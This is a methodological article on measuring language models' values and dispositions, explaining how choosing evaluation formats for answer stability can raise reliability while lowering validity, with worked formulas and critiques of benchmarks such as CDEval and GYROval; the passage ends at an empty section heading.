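# When Choosing Evaluation Formats for Consistency Trades Validity for Reliability

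## What do stability, reliability and validity mean for a language model?

Researchers measure the values, preferences and personality of language models mostly by asking questions. Some give a model questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Others write dilemmas with two defensible options, or ask for advice and classify the reply. They use the results to support claims about a model's politics, its moral priorities or its readiness to act without permission. But the answers often change with how evaluators ask the question, so evaluators commonly trust the method whose answers change least. This can trade validity for reliability, because the scores may become steadier but less informative about the model's values.

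A *format* is a way of asking a question and collecting the answer, such as a rating scale, a choice between two options or a free-text reply. A *disposition* is a model's tendency to respond in a certain way across situations. Evaluators use answers collected in a particular format to learn about a model's dispositions.

### One situation in three formats

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, put the same situations to open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-4.7, in several formats. For one situation, they first showed GLM-4.7 five ready-made responses, one at a time, and asked how similar each was to its own thoughts, on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". GLM-4.7 rated the third response highest, at 4.5 out of 6. That response advised the person to "focus on personal growth and building a support network". Then they showed the responses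 in pairs, each pair in both orders, and asked which was closer to what the model would do or endorse. GLM-4.7 chose the first response in all eight of its comparisons. Finally, they withheld the responses and asked for a short answer in the model's own words. GLM-4.7 recommended getting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources.

Chetvergov and colleagues hold that each task measures something different: what the model endorses in isolation, what it picks under conflict, and what it brings up unprompted. They therefore do not regard the results as contradictory. That is a fair reading, but it does not give an evaluator a single account of what GLM-4.7 values. Across all its answers, stimulation and benevolence (two of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory) came out on top in the model's ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and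 security and achievement in its free answers.

The pattern extends beyond one model. Across the 17 configurations (models with fixed settings) that had complete data, the median rank correlation between value profiles was .73 for ratings and choices, but .43 for ratings and free text. A standard 40-item values questionnaire had almost no correlation with the free-text answers (.037), although that comparison covered different questions and only 14 configurations. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because automatic scorers had to convert the free text into values, and they often disagreed about individual replies.

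Different formats can also give similar results. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and choose among three strategies for handling emotion. When ratings from 1 to 5 replaced the choice, the correlations between the characters' personality traits and their strategies stayed largely the same. Correlations across 50 characters can hold even if individual answers change considerably. Still, the result is a reason to test whether two formats disagree rather than assume it.

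### Steady, reliable, valid

*Stability* is how often one model gives the same answer when an evaluator repeats, rewords or reorders a question. *Reliability*, a term from psychological test theory, is the share of the variation in scores between respondents that is not random error. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended disposition.

Studies of language models often use the word "reliability" to mean stability. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, measure "reliability" as the fraction of a model's responses that stay unchanged after a small edit to the prompt. But stable responses don't guarantee reliable scores. If twenty models answer "agree" to every item on every run, stability is perfect, but reliability is undefined, because it is the share of the variation in scores that reflects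 real differences between models, and these scores don't vary.

Neither stability nor reliability guarantees validity. A kitchen scale that adds 500 grams to everything will show the same wrong weight every time. Similarly, an evaluation format can add differences to the scores that recur on every run but have nothing to do with the disposition being measured.

### Kinds of sameness

"Consistency" covers several things in this literature, and a model can have one of them without another.

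The simplest kind of stability is giving the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, asked twenty models each question 30 or 50 times with the temperature at zero. Agreement between runs ranged from 91.7% to 100%, with a median near 99.5%. Figures that high mostly show that the randomness was off. *GYROval* sensibly doesn't count the repeats as new evidence, and treats some 6,750 responses from a model as about 225 observations. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found much less agreement in a different setting. It asked ten models whether an AI agent should carry out a proposed action, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Depending on the model, all five runs gave the same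 answer in 52.6% to 93.6% of scenarios.

Consistency across paraphrases is a harder test, since rewording a question may slightly change its meaning. To account for this, Jung and colleagues reworded the items of three established tests, on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the consistency of 17 models with that of 150 people who had answered both versions. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, varied the answer scale, pairing 1,235 opinion questions with five reworded scales and six orderings of the options. Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, sometimes switched to the opposite side of the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of responses by about half. Kandlinger and colleagues call response reliability an "engineered property". The training may have taught a model to handle answer scales better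 without giving it firmer opinions, so steady answers don't necessarily show conviction.

When the options are reversed, a model can be consistent in the letter it picks but not in the option it picks. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 value dilemmas, each with two options labeled A and B, and swapped the labels in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with each labeling, so it always chose the same letter but split evenly between two opposed values. Won and colleagues argue that such answers measure position and should not be taken for neutrality. How often the model kept to one letter also depended on how they accessed it. Opus 4.8 did so on 61% of the dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, 39% through the programming interface, and 22% with reasoning switched on.

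*Internal consistency* is how strongly the items of one test correlate across respondents, and testers often report it as Cronbach's alpha. Measuring it requires a sample of respondents. Jung and colleagues left it out because they treat a model as an individual and it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be.

The last kind of stability is a consistent ranking of models, which is the main kind Didenko and colleagues claim for their benchmark. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side of a value axis, such as secular against sacred. When the task changed from acting on a user's behalf to judging someone else's behavior, the average score rose from 0.573 to 0.797 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking was still far more consistent than expected by chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. Rankings in the middle were less stable,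 and one Russian model, T-lite, moved from 19th to 4th.

That ranking held across changes of role, topic, language and temperature. However, Didenko and colleagues did not reword the questions or change the order of the options. A word-based check could identify which option earned points in 141 items, and in 129 of those it was the second. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore have had an inflated score in every condition, and its rank would have looked as stable as if it reflected a value.

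These kinds of consistency seem to go together only partly. Pochampally put 48 of his scenarios in five formats that were meant to be equivalent, and the share of "act" answers moved by only 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Across ten models, those that repeated themselves more over identical runs also shifted less between formats (a rank correlation of −.733), so some consistency does seem to be a property of the model. But Opus 4.8, the steadiest of the ten across formats, also answered B forty times in Won and colleagues' dilemma. An evaluator who reports that a model "is consistent" therefore has to say which change its answers stayed consistent under.

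### The consistency ratio

A simple way to put a number on stability is the consistency ratio, which Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, use to compare factual questions with questions about beliefs. For one question and one model:

consistency ratio = count of the commonest answer ÷ number of valid prompt variants

If an evaluator words a question ten ways and the model gives the same answer to nine of them, the ratio is 0.9. A ratio of 1 means the model gave the same answer every time.

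Two features of the ratio affect comparisons between formats. It ignores the distance between answers, so a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts the same as a change to "strongly disagree". Its minimum also depends on the number of options. With two options, the most common answer always has at least half the count, so the ratio cannot fall below 0.5, but with four options it can fall to 0.25. A two-way forced choice therefore starts with an advantage over a longer scale, whatever the model's disposition.

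Kamal and colleagues tested four model families: Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The factual questions came from two general knowledge and science benchmarks, MMLU and ARC, and from a test of cultural knowledge. The belief-style questions came from the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and a collection called ValueBench. They altered each prompt in seven ways that should leave the task unchanged. Mean consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief-style ones, and the belief-style questions were less stable in all four families. The size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of change:

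| Change to the prompt | Factual | Belief-style | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout (spacing, separators, casing) | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

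Synonyms and logical rewrites made almost no difference between the two groups. Most of the gap comes from how the prompt presents the answers, above all their order and layout.

The figures for option order need some care because the paper does not make clear whether shuffled options were traced back to the originals for belief-style questions. Kamal and colleagues say they translated substituted labels back to the original options, but that when they shuffled options they tracked the correct answer "when one exists", and a belief-style question has none. If they compared only letters, a model that held the same opinion throughout would have looked inconsistent. Without the option-order row, the means of the other six changes are about 0.91 and 0.86, so a smaller gap remains. The study also covers only forced choices at temperature zero, and it names the models by family, without exact versions.

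Kamal and colleagues conclude that a single answer to a political or value question should not count as a stable belief unless it survives such changes. This is only a minimum requirement, because a high ratio can have more than one cause. On a factual question, a model can answer consistently across every variant because it has learned the right answer. On a belief-style question, the same ratio could come from an opinion or from a habit of choosing the middle of the scale.

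### Validity without an answer key

We need evidence beyond answers to the repeated question to tell those causes apart. A measure has *convergent validity* when its scores agree with other measures of the same or a closely related disposition. It has *discriminant validity* when its scores do not track measures of theoretically unrelated traits. It has *criterion validity* when its scores match an independent measure, such as ratings of behavior.

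All three carry over to language models, at least in outline. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to tests of what models can do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) checks personality scores for links that theory predicts, such as between boldness and openness, and for low correlations between unrelated traits. It uses human ratings of 2,500 replies to behavioral prompts as the criterion. Jung and colleagues check whether sexism and racism scores rise together, as they do in people, and whether the sexism score matches the language a model uses in reference letters for men and women. The tests passed the first check and failed the second, so evidence for one kind of validity does not establish another.

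Repetition alone would not have exposed that failure. In another example, from *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another, even if each model gives the same answer every time.

Tests of arithmetic or history have an answer key, so an evaluator can check directly whether one format lets a model show more of what it knows, but tests of values have none. Didenko and colleagues write their items so that both options are legitimate, and Won and colleagues deny that there is a single true value for a measurement to recover. Human judgment can only partly replace an answer key. Three annotators labeled Pochampally's scenarios, and they were unanimous on 79 of the 149 that got a majority label. He treats the labels as an informed reference point, not as ground truth.

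Stability is attractive in that position because measuring it requires no raters and no theory of the disposition, only more answers from the same model, and it yields a number that an evaluator can compare across formats. Didenko and colleagues argue that a value score means something only if it does not swing with incidental details, and they found that only three of fourteen earlier instruments reported statistics on this. An answer that changes with the spacing of the prompt is indeed poor evidence of a value, but the format with the fewest changes does not necessarily give the best evidence. In forced choice, GLM-4.7 picked the same option eight times out of eight, across both orders. But a person who described that situation to the model in a chat would get free text, and the model's free text was about an attorney.

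## How do evaluators choose or weight formats by stability?

When formats disagree, as GLM-4.7's ratings, choices and free answers did, an evaluator has to decide which answers go into the score. Some evaluators decide by stability, giving the steadier format more weight or dropping the questions on which a model's answer changes. Others use only one format and cite the stability of its results as evidence that the format works.

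### Weighting by order flips

*CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the clearest explicit rule of this kind. The benchmark has 2,953 questions on six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's theory of national cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism. GPT-4 generated the questions and the researchers checked them by hand. Each question has two options, one for each end of a dimension. The tested models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now dated, but the rule is still a good illustration of what weighting by stability does.

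Wang and colleagues put every question in three styles. The model answers with a letter (A/B), copies out the option it would choose (Repeat), or says yes or no when asked whether it prefers one option over the other (Compare). Each style comes in two option orders, which makes six prompts per question. The score for a prompt is the share of runs in which the model chose a target end of the dimension, such as individualism, and the final score is a weighted average of the six prompt scores.

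The weights were a response to some models' tendency to answer "yes" in the Compare style whichever option came first. A model that always answers "yes" picks each option once when the order is swapped, so it scores 0.5 in that style on every question. If its other two styles both gave 0.8, an equal average of the three would be 0.7, and the drop would come entirely from always answering "yes".

For each style, Wang and colleagues therefore count U, the number of times the model's choice in one order differs from its choice in the other, over all questions and runs. (The printed formula also sums over the three styles, which would give them all the same U. This looks like a slip.) The weight is then:

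weight of a style = exp(−U/1000) ÷ sum of exp(−U/1000) over the three styles

The two orders of a style share its weight equally. Every extra 1,000 flips divides a style's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. Because Wang and colleagues calculated the weights separately for each model, they ended up with very different mixtures:

| Model | A/B | Repeat | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-chat-7B and Qwen-chat-14B (same weights) | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0 |
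| GPT-4 | 0.714 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.28 | 0.021 | 0.699 |
| Baichuan-chat-13B | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.454 | 0.546 | 0.0 |

The rule worked as intended against yes-saying. The Compare format received a weight of zero, to three decimals, for eight of the 16 models whose weights the paper lists.

### Different models, different mixtures

Weighting formats by each model's stability means that the benchmark no longer gives every model the same test. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen-chat-14B scored about 0.8 on long-term orientation and Llama-2-chat-7B about 0.6. Qwen's score comes almost entirely from picking letters, while more than half of Llama's comes from copying out options. Suppose two models behaved identically, choosing the long-term option 80% of the time when answering by letter and 60% of the time when copying. If one had Qwen-chat-14B's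 weights and the other Baichuan-chat-13B's, their scores would still differ by almost 0.2. It is hard to tell whether anything like this happened, because the paper includes only the combined scores.

Three generations of the ChatGLM model were still more alike than the average pair of models, despite their different mixtures of formats. The second generation's score came almost entirely from Repeat, while the other two generations' scores came mostly from A/B.

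A second problem is that U is a count, not a rate, so it grows with the number of runs. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 once per prompt, ChatGPT and ChatGLM three times, and the remaining models five times. The effect on the weights is large. Assume that a model's choice flips on 10% of comparisons in one style, 30% in another and 50% in the third, that U covers all 2,953 questions, and that every reply contains a choice. The formula then gives:

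| Runs per prompt | Style with 10% flips | Style with 30% flips | Style with 50% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.298 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 0.142 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.948 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

The two less stable styles together supply almost half of the score with one run but about a twentieth with five, even though the model behaves the same way. Adding questions to the benchmark would have the same effect as adding runs. Dividing U by the number of comparisons would fix this, but the evaluator would still have to decide how steeply the weight should fall as flips increase. Wang and colleagues give no reason for their constant of 1,000.

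GPT-4's own weights are puzzling. Compare must have had about 1,640 more flips than A/B for their weights to be 0.139 and 0.714. With a single run there are only 2,953 comparisons, so GPT-4 would have changed its choice on at least 55% of the questions in Compare and, by the same calculation, at least 53% in Repeat. Choosing at random would produce about 50%. Either GPT-4 strongly favored one word or position in both styles, or the actual calculation differed from the printed one.

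### What an order flip detects

Order flips can also happen by chance. Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so a model without a firm preference will sometimes give different answers even if order has no effect. If it chooses the first option's content with probability p in either order, its two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for an evenly divided model and 18% for one that chooses the same content nine times out of ten. If order had no effect in two styles, but one produced even splits and the other nine-to-one choices, the formula would give the second style about 99% of the weight with five runs. The rule therefore favors styles that elicit decisive answers, whether or not the model's preference is really that firm.

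Refusals create the opposite problem. By the formula as printed, a model that refuses in both orders has not changed its choice, so the pair adds nothing to U. A style that drew only refusals would count as perfectly stable and get the largest possible weight. Because the benchmark scores a neutral or unclear reply as 0.5, the model would also look evenly balanced between two cultures. Wang and colleagues say that such replies were rare and had a negligible effect, which is plausible for these models because all three styles require the answer to be just a letter, an option, or yes or no. Assuming the same of models that refuse more often would be risky.

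Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 ten questions from each dimension without answer options and read the replies. In about five sixths of them, GPT-4 discussed both sides and preferred neither. The replies with a clear leaning agreed with the benchmark results. Yet in forced choice GPT-4 averaged 0.77 on long-term orientation, which looks like a marked preference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their three styles do not capture everything a model does. All three are forced choices, so the stability weighting covered only similar formats and left out the open-ended one, in which GPT-4 usually took no side.

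### One format and a stable ranking

In GYROval, Didenko and colleagues reuse CDEval's two-option items, seven topics and scoring method, but not its weights. They point out that the weights let evaluators test different models on different mixtures of prompts. GYROval avoids this problem by using one format for all 20 models.

Didenko and colleagues justify using a single format partly by the near-zero correlation that Chetvergov and colleagues found between questionnaire ratings and free text. They argue that one format avoids the complications of merging several. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the formats disagreed or which one to believe. They also give a reason unrelated to stability, which is that a model is less likely to have memorized newly written scenarios than published survey questions.

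Their main evidence for the benchmark is that it ranks models in a stable way. The 225 vignettes (short scenarios) combine seven topics, four roles and eight facets of value, with one accidental duplicate. For each topic, for example, they ranked the models and then measured how well the seven rankings agreed, using Kendall's W. This coefficient is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 1/m when m rankings are unrelated. They compared each result with 20,000 sets of random rankings:

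| What changes | Rankings compared | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular | Average by chance | 95th percentile by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 | 0.373 |
| Topic | 7 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 | 0.219 |
| Language (English, Russian) | 2 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 | 0.764 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 | 0.764 |

Every figure is well above chance, but the rows are not directly comparable because two rankings agree by luck more easily than seven. The language and temperature rows also cover only eleven of the models. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the procedure is "robust against incidental variations in prompt formulation". That goes further than their design supports, because they used a single prompt template throughout, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

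The fixed option order is another weakness because the option that earned points usually came second. A model that always picked the second option would score about 0.91 on the 141 classifiable items. The second options were also slightly longer on average (73 characters against 68) and contained almost twice as many hedging words, so a model that tended to pick longer or more cautious answers could also score higher.

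Didenko and colleagues disclose most of this. They kept the option order fixed because a pilot with the order reversed had shown no substantial effect, but they have no record of the pilot's size, models or results. They plan to rerun part of the benchmark with the order reversed, which they estimate will cost twice as much. Since the 30 repeats of each question were almost identical, 15 runs in each order would have fitted the original budget.

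The benchmark also has no human baseline or outside criterion, such as observed behavior, for checking the scores, so Didenko and colleagues limit their claims to the relative order of the models, mainly at the top and bottom of the ranking. In four open-weight models, they also found directions in the internal activations that corresponded to the choice, and writing such a direction into a model reversed between 50% and 100% of its answers. They regard this as strong support for construct validity, meaning that the choices reflect the value in question. But because the option order was fixed, steering a model toward the scored value usually also steered it toward the second option. They had set aside 40 control items but left them out of this analysis, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

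### Dropping the answers that change

Filtering is a blunter method than weighting: the evaluator discards whatever fails a stability test and scores the model on the rest. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, used it to study the political views of six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They collected 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries and asked each model to take a side. A statement counted only if the model passed every test on it:

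- The model took the same side on three paraphrases of the statement, and when the two answer labels changed places.
- It took the opposite side when the statement was negated or its meaning reversed.
- It clearly favored one side over 30 samples, with a 95% confidence interval for the share in favor that excluded both 0.45 and 0.55.

The second test makes this filter more informative than a count of order flips. A model that agrees with everything will agree with a statement and its paraphrases, but it will fail this test because it also agrees with the negation. The test is strict enough that it would also reject some human opinions. When six people answered 50 of the statements and their negations, their agreement coefficient was −0.69, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Llama-2-70B, the largest model, reached −0.36.

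Ceron and colleagues had also selected their prompts. For the open models, they tried 14 instructions and kept the six that produced the most replies with a clear stance, counting replies such as "I don't have personal opinions" as invalid. They selected for answerability more than for stability, but the effect is similar because this removes the wordings under which a model is most likely to decline.

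The answers left after such filtering may be an unusual sample of a model's answers. Among the statements that passed, every model except the smallest Llama agreed more often than it disagreed. Left-wing and centrist parties also agree with more of these statements than right-wing parties do, so some of the match with the left could be an artifact of which statements passed. Ceron and colleagues therefore analyzed the disagreements separately and still found a left-wing leaning. Llama-2-70B's disagreements matched left-wing parties on 10% of statements, centrist parties on 5% and right-wing parties on 2.5%.

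Ceron and colleagues' score for a policy area is near zero if a model's stances balance out, but also if very few statements passed the filter. They mark the areas with fewer than six remaining statements, and without those marks a reader could easily mistake an unstable model for a moderate one.

They argue that filtering "strengthens the validity of the results" because scores then varied less between instructions in all models but GPT-3.5. The tests were run within each instruction, so filtering did not guarantee this result. It suggests that answers that withstand rewording also tend to withstand a change of instruction. But this only shows that one kind of stability predicts another. Filtering rules out some artifacts of wording and label order without establishing what the surviving answers measure.

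Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, recommend a filter that compares a model's instability with the differences between models. They asked twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, under 30 system prompts that varied in tone and persona, and repeated one prompt with ten random seeds. For each model and question they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over seeds + spread over prompts) ÷ spread between models

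If the ratio is above 1, they advise against drawing cultural conclusions from that question for that model. This was the case for 49 of 117 model-question pairs. The filter removes a median of four out of ten questions per model, but Qwen2.5-3B would keep all ten and Yi-6B only one. As with CDEval's weights, models end up with different tests. The ratio also depends on which other models are in the study. Adding a few with extreme answers would increase the spread between models and let a question pass, even though the model being tested had not become any steadier.

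Nguyen and Ahmad handle refusals more carefully than the CDEval formula does. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, they leave the spread undefined, because a value of zero would make a model that always refuses look maximally reliable. They state clearly in their discussion that the ratio checks reliability and not validity, although their methods section calls it a "formal validity criterion".

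They first reworded the survey's question about the importance of God to get around refusals by one model, AceGPT-7B. The new version was noisier, with a median ratio of 1.45 against 0.95 for the original. They went back to the original, explaining that claims about validity depend on keeping the survey's own wording. That fidelity was a better reason for choosing the original than its lower noise.

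### How common is the practice?

Explicit weighting by stability appears to be rare. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen earlier instruments and mention weights fitted to each model only for CDEval. Most of the fourteen report no reliability statistics that evaluators could use to select formats. There are at least two documented cases of filtering, both described above, one carried out and one recommended.

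Other evaluators handle unstable answers without changing a format's weight. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study that infers models' preferences from pairwise choices, presents each pair in both orders and averages the results. If a model picks "A" in both orders, the study records a 50–50 preference, on the theory that the model is using "A" to express indifference. In support, it reports that utility models (which assign each outcome a single value) fit the choices much better after this averaging. The same behavior would lower a format's weight in CDEval, but *Utility Engineering* treats it as a finding about the model.

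Repeating the same letter when the options are swapped does not always mean that a model is indifferent. Won and colleagues scored how concentrated a model's choices were, from 0 (an even split on every dilemma) to 1 (always the same option). DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06 through a client that left it little room to reason, giving the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning enabled, it scored 0.63. If the repeated letter had expressed indifference, preferences should not have appeared once the model could reason. Won and colleagues do not claim that the second score is the true one. They recommend reporting how often a model sticks to a letter alongside any average, which an evaluator can do at no extra cost.

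Before combining value profiles from ratings, choices and free text, Chetvergov and colleagues required adequate coverage in all four of their question banks and evidence that a model's profile carried over from one format to another on the same situations. No model configuration met these requirements, so they published the profiles separately. They also ranked models by consistency across formats, but labeled the ranking exploratory and not a measure of quality.

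Evaluators can also measure stability without using it to choose a format. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of extracting a model's answer to a survey question: the probability of the option's label, the probability of the whole option text, and the text the model generates. The probability of the whole option text was the most stable overall. But a method that assigned equal probability to every option, whatever the question, would be even more stable and completely uninformative, so they also tested whether answers moved toward those of a country's population when the prompt named the country. For most models, label probabilities showed the largest improvement, although they were not the most stable method.

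Informal selection is much harder to count. Ceron and colleagues describe their choice of prompts in an appendix, and Didenko and colleagues mention their pilot in a few sentences without figures. An evaluator who tries several wordings and publishes only the one that worked best may leave no record, so the documented cases are a lower bound.

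## How can a more consistent format measure less accurately?

The differences a format adds to scores can recur as dependably as those caused by the disposition being measured, so an evaluator who chooses formats for repeatable results favors formats that produce either kind. A simple model of test scores shows how much this can reduce accuracy.

### Three sources of differences

Suppose an evaluator tests many models in one format. Their scores differ for three reasons: the models have different dispositions, they react differently to the format, and chance affects every run. If these influences are independent of each other, their variances add up:

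variance of the scores = T + M + E

T is the variance that comes from the disposition, M (for "method") is the format variance, and E is random error.

Only differences between models count toward M. If a format raised every model's score by ten points, M would be zero and the ranking would still be right, but each individual score would be wrong. Likewise, the kitchen scale that adds 500 grams to everything still shows which of two parcels is heavier. Format variance is more like a scale that adds 500 grams only to square parcels, which can make a square parcel appear heavier than a round one when it is actually lighter.

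Classical test theory, the source of the term "reliability", divides a score into only two parts, a "true score" and random error. The true score is the average a respondent would get over endless repetitions. McCrae and Mõttus (2019), in *What personality scales measure*, point out that this average can include systematic errors, because they recur every time. Reliability therefore counts format variance as if it were signal:

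reliability = (T + M) ÷ (T + M + E)

Validity in this model is the correlation between the scores and the disposition. The covariance of the two is T, since M and E have nothing to do with the disposition. Dividing T by the two standard deviations, √T and √(T + M + E), and squaring the result gives:

validity² = T ÷ (T + M + E)

This idea of validity is narrower than the weight of all the evidence for an interpretation, and an evaluator cannot calculate it directly because the disposition is unknown. It is still useful for working out the effects of choosing formats by their reliability.

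### What reliability guarantees

T can't be larger than T + M, so validity can't be larger than the square root of reliability. A format with a reliability of 0.49 has a validity of 0.70 at best. This limit is the true part of the saying that there is no validity without reliability. It holds even if the models' reactions to the format are related to their dispositions, as long as the error is random.

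The converse fails, as another way of writing the formula makes clear:

validity² = reliability × T ÷ (T + M)

The last term is the share of the repeatable differences that comes from the disposition. It can take any value from 0 to 1 whatever the reliability is. If T is zero and M is large, the scores can be almost perfectly reliable but have no validity. An evaluator who compares formats by reliability is comparing only the first term of the product.

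Even the true part of the saying depends on what "reliability" means. In *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, the psychometrician Robert Mislevy (1994) argues that validity is possible without reliability if the word refers only to particular statistics, such as internal consistency or agreement between raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended conclusion. The bound above concerns the repeatable share of the variance, so a low value on another index of consistency does not by itself limit validity.

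### A worked example

Two hypothetical formats measure the same disposition, with scores scaled so that the total variance is 10 in both. Format A might be a forced choice in a fixed order, where some models keep choosing the option in the same position. Format B might be a short free-text answer, which varies more from run to run but lets the disposition affect the answer more. The numbers are invented. The last column gives the chance that the format ranks two randomly chosen models correctly, assuming normal distributions.

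| Format | T | M | E | Reliability | Validity | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one sample | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 65% |
| B, one sample | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 75% |
| A, average of six samples | 2 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 65% |
| B, average of six samples | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 83% |

An evaluator who selects by reliability would choose format A. It gives nearly the same scores every time, but 70% of the variance in those scores comes from how the models react to the format.

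Repeated sampling helps B much more than A. Averaging six samples divides the random error by six and leaves the other two parts unchanged. B had a lot of random error, so its validity rises from 0.71 to 0.87, while A had little and its validity barely changes. Even with infinitely many samples, A would reach only 0.47, the square root of 2/9, while B would reach 0.91. Low reliability is therefore the easier fault to fix, because an evaluator can collect more samples. Yet A would still look better on reliability after six samples, at 0.98 compared with 0.90 for B.

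If the format effects of A and B are unrelated, their single-sample scores correlate at only 0.32, the product of the two validities. That low correlation would reveal a problem but not which format is less valid, because the product would be the same if the two validities were swapped. To estimate T, M and E, an evaluator needs a design that separates them, such as one that tests the same models in several formats.

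In studies of people, systematic error can be about as large as the signal. McCrae and Mõttus estimate that the true score accounts for 42% of the variance in a typical scale for a narrow personality trait, such as anxiety or assertiveness. Another 39% is stable bias from whoever fills in the questionnaire, and the rest is random error. By the formulas above, such a scale has a reliability of 0.81 and a validity of 0.65, and removing all the random error would raise its validity only to 0.72. This bias comes from the respondent rather than the question format, but it enters the formulas in the same way.

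The estimate rests on comparisons between respondents. In a six-year study from 1988 that McCrae and Mõttus cite, people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about .80 with their own earlier ones, and so did their spouses' descriptions of them with the spouses' earlier ones. But the self-descriptions correlated with the spouses' descriptions at only about .55. McCrae and Mõttus attribute the difference of .25 to biases that each respondent keeps over the years. Two outside observers don't agree with each other more than they agree with the person, as they should if the difference arose because people know their own inner lives while spouses see only behavior.

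### Steady answers that don't separate the models

Stability, unlike reliability, does not even depend on differences between models. CDEval's weights count order flips within a single model, so they don't show whether a style can distinguish one model from another. If every model gives the same fixed answer, stability is perfect, but reliability is undefined because T, M and E are all zero.

Less extreme versions of this are common in psychology. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave seven well-known laboratory tasks to three groups of students (50, 62 and 42 people) and repeated them about three weeks later. These tasks produce effects that almost every study replicates. To measure how consistently they ranked people, Hedge and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

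ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Reliability in this sense falls when error grows or when people's scores become more alike. In the flanker task, for example, participants report the direction of an arrow while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. In the first group, reaction times to matching arrows had a typical error of 24 milliseconds and an ICC of .74. The slowdown caused by mismatched arrows had a smaller error, 15 milliseconds, but an ICC of only .40. Subtracting one reaction time from the other removed most of the differences between fast and slow people that had made the original times reliable.

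An even clearer case involved large letters made up of small ones. People identified the large letters faster than the small ones, by a similar amount in each session, but the ICC for this advantage was zero. A questionnaire on impulsive behavior, which psychologists had designed to distinguish between people, had ICCs between .70 and .91 in the same groups.

Hedge and colleagues conclude that "reliable" has nearly opposite meanings in two research traditions. Experimenters want an effect that everyone shows to the same degree, so they treat variation between people as noise, but researchers who study individual differences need that variation.

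Evaluations of language models can run into the same conflict. Suppose that in one format, the random error in a model's score has a standard deviation of 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the models' long-run averages also have a standard deviation of 1 point. Reliability is then 0.50. In a second format, the standard deviations are 3 points for the error and 9 for the averages, so reliability is 0.90. The second format ranks the models far better, even though each model's score varies three times as much. Nguyen and Ahmad's filter partly accounts for this because it divides a model's instability by the spread between models, although that spread still includes format variance.

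Scores can also be informative when single answers are unstable. Suppose one model picks the individualist option 60% of the time on every question and another picks it 40% of the time. If an evaluator repeats a question, each model will change its answer 48% of the time. Yet over 500 questions their scores would be about 0.60 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.02, so the evaluator could easily tell them apart. A filter that discarded unstable answers would remove most of the evidence for this difference.

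A format can still be useful when all models answer alike. If every model declines to help with a weapon, that is an important fact about each of them, even though the question can't rank them. Hedge and colleagues likewise stress that low reliability does not make their tasks invalid for studying effects that people share. However, *Clarifying the reliability paradox* explains that poor reliability shrinks the measured differences between groups, and that some studies have wrongly assumed it matters only for comparisons between individuals. It would also shrink the measured differences between open-weight and proprietary models.

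### The attenuation paradox

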